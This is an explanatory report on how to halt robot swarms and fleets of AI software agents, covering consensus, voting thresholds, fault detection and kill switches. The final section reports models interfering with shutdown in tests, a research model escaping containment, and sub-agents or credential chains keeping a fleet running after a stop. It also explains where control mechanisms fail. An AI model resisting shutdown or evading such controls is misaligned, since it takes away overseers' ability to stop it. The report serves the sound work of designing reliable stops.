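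A simpler option for robots with synchronized clocks is to agree on a time to act instead of relying on an instant signal. If the four quadcopters carrying the crate have all stored 14:03:20 as the time to start descending, they don't need to exchange messages at that moment. If their clocks differ by at most 0.1 seconds and they descend at 0.5 m/s, one corner of the crate would be at most 5 cm lower than another.

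### Averaging without the extremes

If the robots have to choose that time themselves, each can start with a proposal and repeatedly average it with its neighbours' values. A single robot that reports false values can ruin a plain average. Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR) averaging limits the damage by having each robot discard the F highest and F lowest values among its neighbours at each step and average the rest with its own.

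Suppose a quadcopter proposes to land in 20 seconds, and its six neighbours report 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 600 seconds. The last neighbour is compromised, and its false value is meant to keep the swarm in the air. A plain average of all seven values is 103 seconds. With F = 1, the quadcopter discards 600 and 18, and the average of the remaining five values is 20.4 seconds. The compromised robot could instead report 22 and raise the result slightly, but it can't push the result beyond the range of the honest values.

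Robots can also discard honest information. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two groups in which every robot is linked to all the others in its own group and to exactly one in the other. With 50 robots in each group, every robot has 50 neighbours. If one group starts at 20 seconds and the other at 60, each robot discards the one value that differs from its own. The groups never agree, even though every robot reports its value honestly.

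Whether W-MSR works therefore depends on a property called robustness, and the number of neighbours is a poor guide to it. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside that group. If no robot has more than F misbehaving neighbours, W-MSR works on any network that is (2F + 1)-robust. A related condition applies when F limits the number of misbehaving members in the whole swarm, and *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) proves that this condition is necessary for W-MSR to work.

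The invented swarm does badly by this measure. Suppose the quadcopters fly in staggered rows, so that each one away from the edges has two neighbours in its own row, two in the row ahead and two behind. If the front half of the swarm proposes 20 seconds and the back half 60, each robot along the dividing line has only two neighbours in the other half. With F = 2, it discards both, so the swarm stays split. With F = 5, a robot would discard all six of its neighbours.

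Checking a given network is hard too. Zhang and colleagues show that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known fast method works for every network. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) names this as an obstacle to using robustness in robot teams. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses the filters described for geofences to keep robots in a sufficiently robust formation as they move. That may be useful before a stop, but halted robots can't move to preserve the network.

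W-MSR also only brings the values closer and closer together, so designers have to decide when they are close enough. It is better suited to agreeing on a landing time or a common speed than to making a yes-or-no decision to halt.

### One vote or six

For that decision, a swarm can simply count votes. The five compromised members of the invented swarm can all vote to halt when there is no danger, or all keep quiet when there is. The threshold determines which of these works:

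| Votes needed to halt | Can the five halt the swarm by themselves? | Honest votes needed if the five keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, any one of them can | 1 |
| 5 | yes, together | 5 |
| 6 | no | 6 |
| 51 | no | 51 |
| 96 or more | no | impossible, as there are only 95 |

Six is the lowest threshold at which the five compromised robots can't cause a false stop, and it is the same f + 1 as in Lenzen and Rybicki's method. However, six honest robots then have to notice the danger. If the danger is so small that only one quadcopter and its six neighbours can sense it, the swarm can still stop with one compromised robot among those seven, but not with two. If the five were scattered at random, two or more would be among the seven about 4% of the time. An attacker who could choose their positions would achieve this more often.

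Healthy quadcopters can also halt the swarm by mistake. Suppose each of the 95 has a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting a danger that isn't there during a flight. With a threshold of one, these errors would halt the swarm in 9% of flights. A threshold of six almost eliminates such halts if no members are compromised. But if the five compromised members have already voted to halt, one mistaken report supplies the sixth vote, and the chance of a false halt is 9% again. A threshold of seven would cut it to 0.4%, but seven healthy quadcopters, rather than six, could then have to detect a real danger before the swarm halts.

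Each vote must carry its sender's signature, or one robot could cast all six. Six signed votes also prove to any robot that the swarm has reached its threshold, so robots can spread them by gossip, like an operator's stop command. Six signatures of 64 bytes each total 384 bytes, which would fit into two of the 250-byte radio frames that St-Onge and colleagues used.

A simpler rule would have each robot stop once enough of its neighbours have stopped, without relaying votes, but this may not work. In the staggered rows, a robot in front of a line of halted robots has only two halted neighbours, so with a threshold of three the stop would not spread past that line.

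When only one robot can see a danger, such as a child below it, that robot should halt at once instead of waiting for six votes. A designer could also let its single vote halt its immediate neighbours. Five compromised robots could then halt at most 30 healthy ones. The neighbours mustn't vote to halt just because they have halted, or one compromised robot could halt six neighbours, whose votes would then halt the whole swarm.

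### When a robot can halt alone

The impossibility results apply to groups whose members must all do the same thing. Most robots can stop safely even if the others don't. If one quadcopter hovers while the other 99 keep flying, the swarm has not reached agreement, but the quadcopter is safe as long as the others avoid it. Waiting for them to agree has no benefit and would let a dead or compromised member delay the stop.

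The six signed votes don't require consensus either. Robots vote only to stop, so there are no conflicting decisions to reconcile. A robot that receives the votes late stops late, and one that never receives them keeps going, as it would if it missed an operator's command.

Agreement is better suited to restarting the swarm than to stopping it. Robots that take off while others are still landing may collide, so they should all wait at a synchronization barrier until every robot is ready. If one robot is dead, the swarm stays on the ground, which is inconvenient but safe. If there is an operator, the operator should still be the one to release the stop, because a latched stop would be little protection if the swarm could vote to cancel it.

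Some robots can't safely halt alone, such as those carrying a shared load or those in a fleet like the one at Docklands, where timing kept the drones apart. If such drones all stopped at the same instant, they would stay roughly as far apart as the schedule had put them, but stopping one after another could leave a halted drone in the path of a moving one.

A third case is robots that follow each other closely. If two robots travel at 10 m/s with a gap of 5 m and the one behind starts braking a second late, it needs 10 m more to stop and hits the one in front. Holding a vote first wouldn't necessarily help, because both would keep moving while they voted, covering 13 m in a 1.3-second vote. With a wider gap, they don't need to vote. The invented quadcopters fly about 58 m apart, so each has room to stop on its own.

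The crate has no such gap to widen, but before takeoff the four quadcopters can each store the same landing time, set well before their batteries would run low. If their radios fail, they still set the crate down together, provided their clocks and motors work.

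## Finding, excluding and disabling members that do not stop

A stop can work on 95 of the 100 hypothetical quadcopters and leave the five compromised ones in the air. If those five have no working kill switch or hardware timer, only other robots or people can stop them before their batteries run out. Someone first has to find out which robots are still running.

### Missed heartbeats

The easiest robots to find are those that have stopped signalling. *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009) describes a test for failed robots based on the way some species of firefly flash in unison. Each robot flashes its lights at regular intervals and adjusts its timing to its neighbours' until they all flash together. A robot that has broken down completely stops flashing, and its neighbours detect this. A summary with the same title from IRIDIA, the Brussels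 laboratory behind the method, reports that working robots identified failed ones correctly and promptly.

In *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, a robot that detects its own fault may also report it by stopping its flashes on purpose. Its neighbours treat it as faulty whether the stop was deliberate or caused by the fault.

Silence is a poor guide to whether a robot has stopped moving. A quadcopter goes quiet if it lands and loses power, but also if its transmitter fails, in which case it may still be flying. A compromised quadcopter can keep flashing its signal normally. The operator can use missed heartbeats to list the robots to look for, but not to tell which ones are moving.

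### Why half-broken robots do more harm than dead ones

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield disabled robots to see which faults did the most damage. Ten small wheeled robots had to travel as a group towards an infrared beacon. A robot that hadn't needed to avoid a neighbour for 2.5 seconds turned back towards the group. Robots that could see the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than those that couldn't. These two rules moved the group towards the beacon as long as at least five robots were working, although no robot could sense the beacon's direction.

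Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the group took to leave the broken robots behind, with ten runs for each case:

| Failure | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (the time needed to move the same distance) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 s |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 s, but the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

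One completely dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, while one with dead motors but working signals delayed it by more than nine minutes. The healthy robots drove around the dead robot as an obstacle. They treated the one that was still signalling as part of the group and kept turning back towards it. With two such robots, as many as three healthy ones got stuck beside them.

Larger swarms should do worse, because they are wider and this kind of swarm moves more slowly as it grows. Bjerknes and Winfield estimate that the time to get away rises by 87.9 seconds for each robot in the swarm. They assume that the swarm copes if at most 10% of its members are broken, and that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails. On these figures, a swarm of 40 has an even chance of getting away. A swarm of 100 would need nearly two and a half hours, during which about 26 robots would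 break down. These estimates extrapolate far beyond trials with ten robots and one task, but they undermine the idea that adding robots always makes a swarm more robust.

The result also matters for how a robot should halt. A halted robot has to keep repeating the stop command for others. If it also keeps sending the signals that hold the swarm together, robots that missed the command may gather around it. This might help an operator by keeping the stragglers in one place, but it isn't dependable, because six of the ten swarms escaped from two anchors.

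*Anticipating Degradation* compares shutting a failing robot down on the spot with sending it back to base while it can still drive. In simulations, robots that shut down in the field tended to form clusters. Working robots spent longer getting around these clusters and so were more likely to break down in the same place. In an arena with three 2 m wide corridors, the stopped robots could block the way completely.

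With a realistic fault detector, swarms that sent robots back early collected at least 64% more resources than swarms that shut them down on the spot, in every setting but one. Much of this gap arose because the detector raised the alarm too early for the shutdown method. When shutdowns were ideally timed, the two methods mostly performed similarly. Either way, a failing robot that still obeys should probably park somewhere harmless, but neither method works on a robot that has stopped obeying.

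### Watching how neighbours move

Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, developed a way for robots to judge each other's behaviour. They tested it on 20 simulated wheeled robots:

1. Each robot observes the others within a metre and describes each one by six yes-or-no features. One feature is whether the robot has covered more than 15% of the distance it could have covered in ten seconds.
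2. An algorithm modelled on the immune system treats common combinations of features as normal and rare ones as abnormal.
3. After nine seconds, the robots share their verdicts. A joint verdict needs more than five votes.

In tests with one faulty robot, the swarm recognized it 89% of the time on average, across four simple group behaviours, when its motors failed or its proximity sensors gave high or random readings. Faults that had little effect on the robot's movement were much harder to find. While the swarm was foraging, a fault in the sensor that locates neighbours went unnoticed 99% of the time, because the robots barely used that sensor.

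The swarm classified healthy robots correctly 97–99% of the time. At that rate, between one and three healthy quadcopters in a swarm of 100 would be wrongly classified as faulty at any moment. Detection took about 51 seconds, and more than twice as long when the robots' clocks were not synchronized. A quadcopter flying at 10 m/s covers 510 m in 51 seconds.

Learning normal behavior from the majority is also risky during a stop, because the algorithm might flag the first robots to halt as abnormal, or classify ignoring the order as normal if many robots do it. It makes more sense to use a fixed rule that any robot still moving after the time allowed for landing has failed to stop, whatever the reason.

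Even seeing that a neighbour is moving can be difficult. A moving robot has to subtract its own motion from what it sees. Shefi et al. of Bar-Ilan University note that robots' estimates of their own motion are highly prone to error. A quadcopter that has landed no longer has this problem, though it may have a worse view.

### Accusations and blocklists

Once some robots have identified a member that sends false information, the rest can ignore it. W-MSR averaging limits such a robot's influence by discarding extreme values, but doesn't identify it. In *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023), a robot that detects another misbehaving sends out a signed accusation naming it. The others pass the accusation on, and each robot decides for itself which robots to block.

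Compromised robots can make accusations too. Wardega and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a healthy robot never accuses another healthy robot, so if robot A accuses robot B, at least one of them must be compromised. Each robot treats every accuser and the robot it accused as a pair. It then selects as many pairs as possible without using any robot twice (a maximum matching) and blocks both robots in every selected pair.

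In an example with seven robots, robots 1 and 6 report false sightings of a moving target. Robot 3 can see the real target and accuses both. Robots 0 and 5 each travel to a false location, find nothing, and accuse the robot that sent them. The matching pairs 3 with 6 and 0 with 1, so the swarm ignores sightings from those four and relies on 2, 4 and 5. Robots 0 and 3, which are healthy but on the blocklist, continue to follow the target and pass on messages.

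Each pair contains at least one compromised robot, so the list can never contain more healthy robots than compromised ones. In the invented swarm, five compromised quadcopters could get at most five healthy ones blocked. Accusing all 95 healthy quadcopters would not raise that limit, because each compromised one can be in only one pair.

The same rule limits honest witnesses. If a single healthy quadcopter saw all five compromised quadcopters misbehave and no other robot accused them, the matching could use only one of its five accusations, and the other four would stay off the list. The swarm can block every compromised robot only if each group of k compromised robots has at least k different healthy accusers between them.

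Wardega and colleagues' method also needs fewer connections than W-MSR. Accusations must reach every healthy robot even if none of the F compromised robots passes them on, and F + 1 separate routes are enough to ensure this. With five compromised quadcopters, six routes are enough, and six neighbours can provide that many, at least away from the swarm's edges.

Wardega and colleagues simulated 200 healthy robots tracking a target among 100 compromised ones. Every healthy robot eventually blocked all 100, though the paper gives the time this took as both 200 and 400 time steps. In another simulation, 45 attackers among 145 robots broadcast false clock times. The attackers could push healthy robots' clocks forward by 1,000 steps until the healthy robots had blocked them, which took about 400 steps. During that period, the swarm could not have relied on a shared landing time.

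The guarantee no longer holds if healthy robots make mistakes. If one wrongly accuses another, the matching may block both, though neither is compromised. Wardega and colleagues leave this problem to future work, but even in simulation, Tarapore and colleagues' robots misjudged healthy neighbours 1–3% of the time.

A healthy robot that never received the stop command also keeps moving, so it can look faulty. The swarm can ignore messages from a suspect robot, but it should therefore keep sending that robot the stop command.

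### Making bad reports expensive

Some swarms use tokens to limit false reports. The robots keep a blockchain, a record of transactions that every robot has a copy of and no single robot can rewrite. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues, 2024) presents such a scheme for 15 simulated robots that jointly train a model to predict each other's paths.

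Each robot starts with 21 tokens and deposits five to submit its version of the model. If that version differs too much from the shared one, the robot loses its deposit. After four rejections it has one token left and can't submit again. The scheme also ranks the seven models in each round by how typical they are. The robots that submitted the two least typical models lose tokens to the robots that submitted the other five.

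Some protection was necessary, because without it a single faulty robot that sent random values kept the shared model from settling. But a clever attacker can aim for the reward. Pacheco and colleagues describe one that does no training and earns tokens by guessing the next shared model.

Token schemes also depend on most of the robots being honest at the start. Zakir and colleagues tested an earlier scheme in which the robots estimate how much of a floor is white. When half of the original swarm was Byzantine and reported zero, the shared estimate fell towards zero. The scheme then rejected honest newcomers because their reports were too far from the false average.

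The bigger problem for an operator trying to halt a swarm is that a robot's tokens depend on what it reports, not on how it moves. A compromised quadcopter could submit good data, collect tokens and keep flying.

### Voting members out

Zakir and colleagues' own system is for open swarms, in which robots come and go. The members vote on whom to remove, under rules stored on a blockchain:

1. About every eight minutes, each robot checks the others' recent reports and proposes a vote if it finds a suspect.
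2. A vote begins when half of the swarm, and at least five robots, have proposed one.
3. Each robot with voting rights submits a list of suspects. Voting stays open for five blocks, the batches in which the blockchain records data. Blocks are at least 15 seconds apart.
4. The swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the submitted lists and has at least five votes.

Newcomers can vote only after contributing a set number of valid estimates, which was either one or ten in the experiments. The original members can vote from the start.

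Each robot can keep its test for suspects private, so an attacker can't look up the limit and stay just inside it. In the experiments, all honest robots used the same test. They first flagged three or more nearly identical reports as collusion. If they found none, they flagged reports unusually far from the average. Byzantine robots voted against robots whose reports were close to the average.

In three simulated experiments, the swarm removed a similar or larger share of Byzantine robots, and mistakenly removed a smaller share of honest ones, when the probation was longer.

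The first experiment started with 12 robots, four of them Byzantine. For each robot removed, three joined, each with a 50% chance of being Byzantine. Against naive attackers, which always report zero, both probation periods correctly removed attackers at similar rates, but the shorter one also removed more honest robots. Evasive attackers, which stay close to the average, were harder to catch, and about a third of the swarm remained Byzantine. The swarm's estimate was still within five percentage points of the truth, which is a success for measuring a floor, but an operator who wants every robot halted could still have a third of them running.

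In the second experiment, all 12 original robots were honest and every newcomer was Byzantine. Two arrived at each of five set times, and two more after every removal. The Byzantine share peaked at 80% with the long probation and 100% with the short one. No newcomers arrived in the last 15 minutes, and the long probation then brought the share back below 33%.

It stayed high with the short probation because the newcomers gained votes early enough to expel honest founders. Only founders could add blocks to the blockchain, so losing them could also stop the voting.

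In the third experiment, half of the newcomers were honest on average. The long probation almost eliminated the evasive attackers, but the swarm also expelled many honest robots. This happened partly because honest robots' reports become more alike as the swarm nears agreement, and the test can wrongly flag that similarity as collusion.

Zakir and colleagues repeated the second experiment with real robots, starting with eight in a one-square-metre arena and adding newcomers up to a limit of 24. They ran it once for each combination of attacker and probation, and the number of robots fell much as it had in simulation. These four runs show that the system can work on real hardware, but they are far too few to establish a removal rate.

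The process would be slow for the invented swarm. A quadcopter can fly almost 5 km in the eight minutes between checks. Even if a vote began immediately, five blocks would take at least 75 seconds, or 750 m of flight. The threshold of half the lists would also be hard to reach when the offence is a movement, because only about six neighbours can see a quadcopter fly past, whereas every member can read a report on the blockchain. And if poor connections let only ten lists arrive in time, the five compromised members would have enough votes to expel a healthy one.

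### Excluded but still flying

Excluding a member does not switch off its motors. A quadcopter on every blocklist can fly for as long as before, and its computer may not detect that the other members now ignore its messages. Exclusion alone therefore scores zero on the measure used for the other stop functions, the share of members halted.

Excluding a compromised member protects the functions that halt the others, because a member the swarm ignores can't vote to halt or restart it. Chargers that check permission can also use the list of excluded members to refuse power, so an excluded robot stops when its current charge runs out.

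But ignoring a robot completely would be dangerous. The drones of Balázs and colleagues avoided collisions by using the positions and velocities their neighbours broadcast. Healthy quadcopters that discard everything an excluded member sends will lose track of an aircraft flying among them, but the position it broadcasts may be false. The healthy quadcopters need to detect it with their own sensors, or land.

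### Compromise that spreads

Blocklists and votes both rely on attackers remaining a minority, and Wardega and colleagues also assume that the set of compromised robots doesn't change. Both assumptions could fail if a compromise spreads from robot to robot. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness that made this possible in the Bluetooth set-up function of several walking robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, including the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid G1. An attacker within radio range could take full control of a robot, which could then take over other vulnerable Unitree robots nearby without any action by their owners. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out.

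The disclosure showed that such spreading was possible, not that it had happened among robots in use. But robots in a swarm usually run the same software and stay within radio range of each other, and these conditions suit this kind of attack. If each compromised quadcopter in the invented swarm could take over one healthy quadcopter per minute, the five would become 10, then 20, 40 and 80. The whole swarm would be compromised within five minutes, before Zakir and colleagues' robots would have made their first scheduled check.

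A robot that learns of the attack could switch off the vulnerable radio, but only if it doesn't need that radio to receive the stop. This is another reason for a separate stop receiver, which should also run different software.

### Blocking and catching runaways

Healthy ground robots can physically block another member. Wardega and colleagues mention earlier research in which patrolling robots surround one that leaves its proper route so it cannot move. Bjerknes and Winfield cite work by Christensen and colleagues as an example of robots that can grab a failed member and remove it.

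In principle, three robots can trap a round robot of the same size. If they press against it from three evenly spaced directions, the gaps between them are only about 73% of its width. Trapping five runaway robots would take 15 guards. The guards need enough grip to avoid being pushed aside, and they can't power down until somebody arrives. If the swarm has identified the wrong robot, the guards will trap a healthy one.

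In the air, a faster drone has to chase the runaway. Suppose the five compromised quadcopters leave the same point at 10 m/s in five evenly spaced directions, and one interceptor follows a minute later at 20 m/s. It catches the first quadcopter 1.2 km out, two minutes after the five left. The others are also 1.2 km out by then, and each chase takes longer than the one before. The interceptor reaches the second at almost four minutes, the third at seven and a half, and the fourth at nearly 15, just before its battery runs out, so it never reaches the fifth. Five interceptors launched together after the same one-minute delay could catch all five by the two-minute mark.

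Interceptor drones that fire nets can tow away a small quadcopter so that it doesn't drop where they caught it. Other interceptors are meant to bring down several targets. In 2021, the US manufacturer Raytheon reported that its Coyote Block 3, a reusable interceptor without an explosive warhead, had defeated a group of ten drones in a US Army test, though that group was small compared with the invented swarm.

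### High-power microwaves

A high-power microwave weapon disrupts or damages a drone's electronics with a strong pulse or beam of radio energy. The drone doesn't have to accept a command, so the weapon can work on a compromised one, and it can hit several drones at once.

In April 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence announced that soldiers had used such a weapon against more than 100 drones in trials in Wales, bringing down two swarms in a single engagement. The ministry gave its range as up to 1 km. In August 2025, the US manufacturer Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas system in Indiana and reported that it had disabled all 61 drones flown against it, 49 of them at once. Both organizations have an interest in the weapon's success, and both reported on prepared tests in which the crew was waiting for the drones. A quadcopter from the invented swarm would fly out of a 1 km range in 100 seconds.

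A wide beam can't hit only the five compromised quadcopters among 95 healthy ones. The operator should land the healthy ones first if possible, which also makes the runaways easy to identify because they are the only ones still flying. The pulse might also disable the electronics that release a drone's parachute, so the drone could fall without one.

A one-kilogram quadcopter flying at 10 m/s and a height of 50 m would hit the ground with about 540 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance. For one category of drones allowed to fly over people, the US aviation authority limits injury to what a rigid object would cause by transferring about 34 joules. A real impact transfers only part of the drone's energy, but 540 joules is about 16 times that figure. Suppose each falling quadcopter endangers one square metre, and there is one person for every 100 square metres below. Dropping all 100 quadcopters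 would then hit one person on average, while dropping only the five runaways would hit an average of 0.05.

The law also limits who may do this. US federal law treats drones as aircraft and makes it a crime to destroy or disable one without authority. Congress originally gave only a few federal departments the power to bring down threatening drones, then extended it to trained state and local police in December 2025. An operator who wants this backup has to arrange it with an authorized agency before the flight, because each quadcopter has only 15 minutes of charge and a call made after losing control would probably come too late.

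## What carries over to fleets of software agents

A software agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, and the model reads the result and chooses the next action. A fleet is many of these agents running at the same time. They may share files, message each other and start sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

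In some ways software agents are easier to stop than robots. An agent doesn't fall to the ground when it loses power, and a data centre rarely loses a quarter of its messages. But a quadcopter has no copies and does nothing more once its rotors stop, whereas a stopped agent may have a copy, a sub-agent or a queued job that carries on.

Many fleets also have a central point of control. The agents may divide the work among themselves, but if they all run on one company's computers and use that company's model, the company can stop them there. A fleet spread across other people's machines is much closer to a decentralized swarm.

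### Cutting off the model

The Army's kill switch had its own radio and processor, so it could stop a drone whose flight controller had frozen. A stop for software agents also has to run outside the agent's own program. It can be in the scheduler, which decides which jobs run; in the hypervisor, which divides one computer into several virtual ones and can pause any of them; or in the model server, which runs the AI model. The stop shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation, because some models have interfered with shutdown in tests (Stanford Law School, *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, 2026).

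OpenAI's stop for its research jobs works at the model server. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the jobs using its models across its research infrastructure. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model reads the job's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
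2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay occurs because the server caches recent permissions instead of looking them up for every request. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. An agent that acts every two seconds (an invented rate, which the examples below also use) could take 17 more actions in 35 seconds.

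If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the server refuses all requests until the system is working again. The Army made the opposite choice and let a drone keep flying when its kill switch failed. A fail-safe design is practical for OpenAI because halting a research job usually only delays it, though one fault in Control Room could halt all of these jobs together. According to 凤凰网, the system covers all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services use a separate, more centralized system, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to them.

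Cutting off the model stops the agent from choosing new actions, but it doesn't stop a program the agent has already started. If the agent has started a script that sends 10,000 emails, the script can finish without the model. The operator also has to pause the virtual computer running the script.

Separate hardware can also stop an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Sentry, a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the computer that hosts them. NVIDIA states that Sentry can quarantine, within milliseconds, an agent that tries to leave its boundary. That is far quicker than 35 seconds, but the figure is NVIDIA's own and doesn't cover an agent that does damage without leaving the boundary.

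#### The time before anyone decides

OpenAI's 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI broke out of its restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and somebody ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. The episode lasted up to 2 hours 48 minutes, almost 300 times the 35 seconds.

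A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent acting every two seconds could take 1,800 actions during those two periods. A faster switch would barely reduce that number because it would shorten neither period, so the actions most likely to cause damage need a check before they happen.

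*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes other ways people fail to use a stop. The person best placed to intervene may not be allowed to, because agents have nothing like an escalator's red button, which anyone nearby can press. San Francisco's firefighters had the same problem with Waymo's cars. An agent can also drift off course so gradually that no single step seems to justify a stop. And people sometimes don't use a stop that is available, as when a pilot continues an unstable landing approach instead of going around.

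### Cancelled work that goes ahead

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software package that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. Frameworks have their own controls, such as a "cancel" function, a time limit or a pause for human approval. An operator would naturally assume that pressing "cancel" stops all further activity.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested that assumption on six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The test programs contained no AI model, so only the framework's behaviour could affect the result. Each program recorded exactly when a tool did something irreversible, such as sending an email.

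None of the six frameworks passed every test. In five, a pause for approval held back only the action that needed approval. The framework carried out any other action planned for the same step while the operator was still deciding, so rejecting the plan came too late to stop that other action. The sixth offers a review only after the action. Khan also found tools that finished their work after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. The frameworks handled time limits differently, and one did not allow a limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt.

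In live tests with real models, 215 of 1,200 runs carried out an action during an approval pause. This happened every time the model planned the risky combination. In ordinary customer-service tasks, however, the models tended to make changes one at a time, so it seldom happened. Khan also collected 13 public incidents that confirm other failures occur in practice, including work that continued after cancellation, but these incidents don't establish how often such failures occur.

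Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that must approve each action before it takes effect. Once a run is cancelled, the gate refuses all further actions from it. The gate blocked every violation found in the tests and added about a millisecond per action. It works only if every tool goes through it, just as a relay can cut power to a robot's motors only if the battery has no other connection to them.

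#### Sub-agents and queued jobs

Stopping an agent may not stop the sub-agents it has delegated work to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervisor agent that the operator terminates while its sub-agents keep running unnoticed. It recommends passing the interruption down from parent to sub-agent. Like a relayed stop command, this fails to reach the agents below any sub-agent that has crashed or refuses to pass on the order. It is safer to label every job with the original task's ID, so that the model server can reject all of that task's jobs at once.

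Guidance on agents has been slow to address this. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a risk-management profile for agents in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile recommends automatic shutdown when an agent crosses set thresholds, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards against agents that circumvent either. Stanford Law School's review criticizes the profile for treating a fleet as one entity: "Killing the parent does not recall the children." The review doesn't test the controls it proposes from its own catalogue, but Khan's measurements and OpenAI's failed shutdown support its complaint that a single switch isn't enough.

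*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of a stop that appears complete but isn't. An agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator then successfully cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and confirms that its program has exited. But the queue had already accepted the message, so a worker on another computer can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a purchase.

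Checking each queue separately isn't enough either. Service P may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and service Q may report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives. Both reports are true when made, but work hasn't stopped because the message is still in transit.

Zhu and Wang's solution gives each authorization a version number. To stop a task, the operator retires the current number so no one can issue new permissions under it. Each outside service then installs a barrier that rejects actions carrying the old number, and the services account for every message sent between them. The result is "quiescent" if everything balances, "not quiescent" if work is known to remain, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. A timeout never counts as success, which is also the right rule for a drone that has stopped answering.

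In the tests, a scheduled action still went through in both runs where the operator only cancelled the task, and in one run where the operator only retired the number. With the barrier installed, the service rejected the action in both corresponding runs. It also rejected the action in two further runs, one after a restart and one from an outdated process. These are small tests on a purpose-built system, and the method can't certify a service that provides no information about its pending work.

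### A thousand agents with ten-minute credentials

The software counterpart of a robot's lease is a short-lived credential, a digital pass that an agent presents when it asks another computer to do something. The credential expires unless the server that issued it renews it. A compromised robot can ignore its lease because it enforces the lease itself, but the computer that receives an agent's request checks the agent's credential. An agent that refuses to stop therefore can't extend its own credential.

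Suppose 1,000 agents have credentials that last ten minutes, and at noon the operator tells the issuing server to refuse all renewals. If each agent renews its credential only at the last moment, the remaining lifetimes at noon are spread evenly between zero and ten minutes. After t minutes, the number of agents with a valid credential is

N(t) = 1,000 × (1 − t/10)

In practice, an agent would renew early in case the issuing server was briefly unavailable. If each agent renews when five of its ten minutes are left, all of them have between five and ten minutes remaining at noon, so none stops before 12:05.

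| Time | Still valid, renewing at the last moment | Still valid, renewing at half-time |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12:02:30 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 12:05 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 12:07:30 | 250 | 500 |
| 12:10 | 0 | 0 |

If agents renew their access halfway through its term, each keeps it for 7.5 minutes on average after noon. At one action every two seconds, the fleet takes 225,000 more actions. A stop at the model server that takes 35 seconds would limit this to at most 17,500. Expiry is therefore a poor first choice for an operator who can reach the model server, but it also stops agents that the operator has forgotten about or can't reach.

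One-minute credentials would cut the 225,000 actions to 22,500. The issuing server would have to handle about 33 renewals a second instead of three, which is easy for a computer. The drawback, as with a robot's lease, is that a shorter server outage can halt healthy agents. If agents renew halfway through a credential's life, ten-minute credentials last through any outage shorter than five minutes, whereas one-minute credentials start to expire after 30 seconds, and the whole fleet has stopped after a minute.

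#### What happens after 12:10

All of this assumes an agent can't create new credentials. Suppose an agent's credential expires at 12:09, and just before then it issues a ten-minute credential to a sub-agent. The sub-agent can work until about 12:19 and issue a credential to another sub-agent before its own expires. The fleet then keeps running, like the robots behind the hill that renewed each other's leases.

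To prevent this, a sub-agent's credential must expire no later than its parent's. Its permissions should also be no wider. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, write this second rule as

Scope(c) ⊆ Grant(agent(c)) ∩ Scope(p)

In one system, a sub-agent may take an action only if the administrator allows it to and its parent agent may take that action too. The system also puts leases, deadlines and quotas on each branch of the tree of agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a legal version, in which withdrawing an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from that authority.

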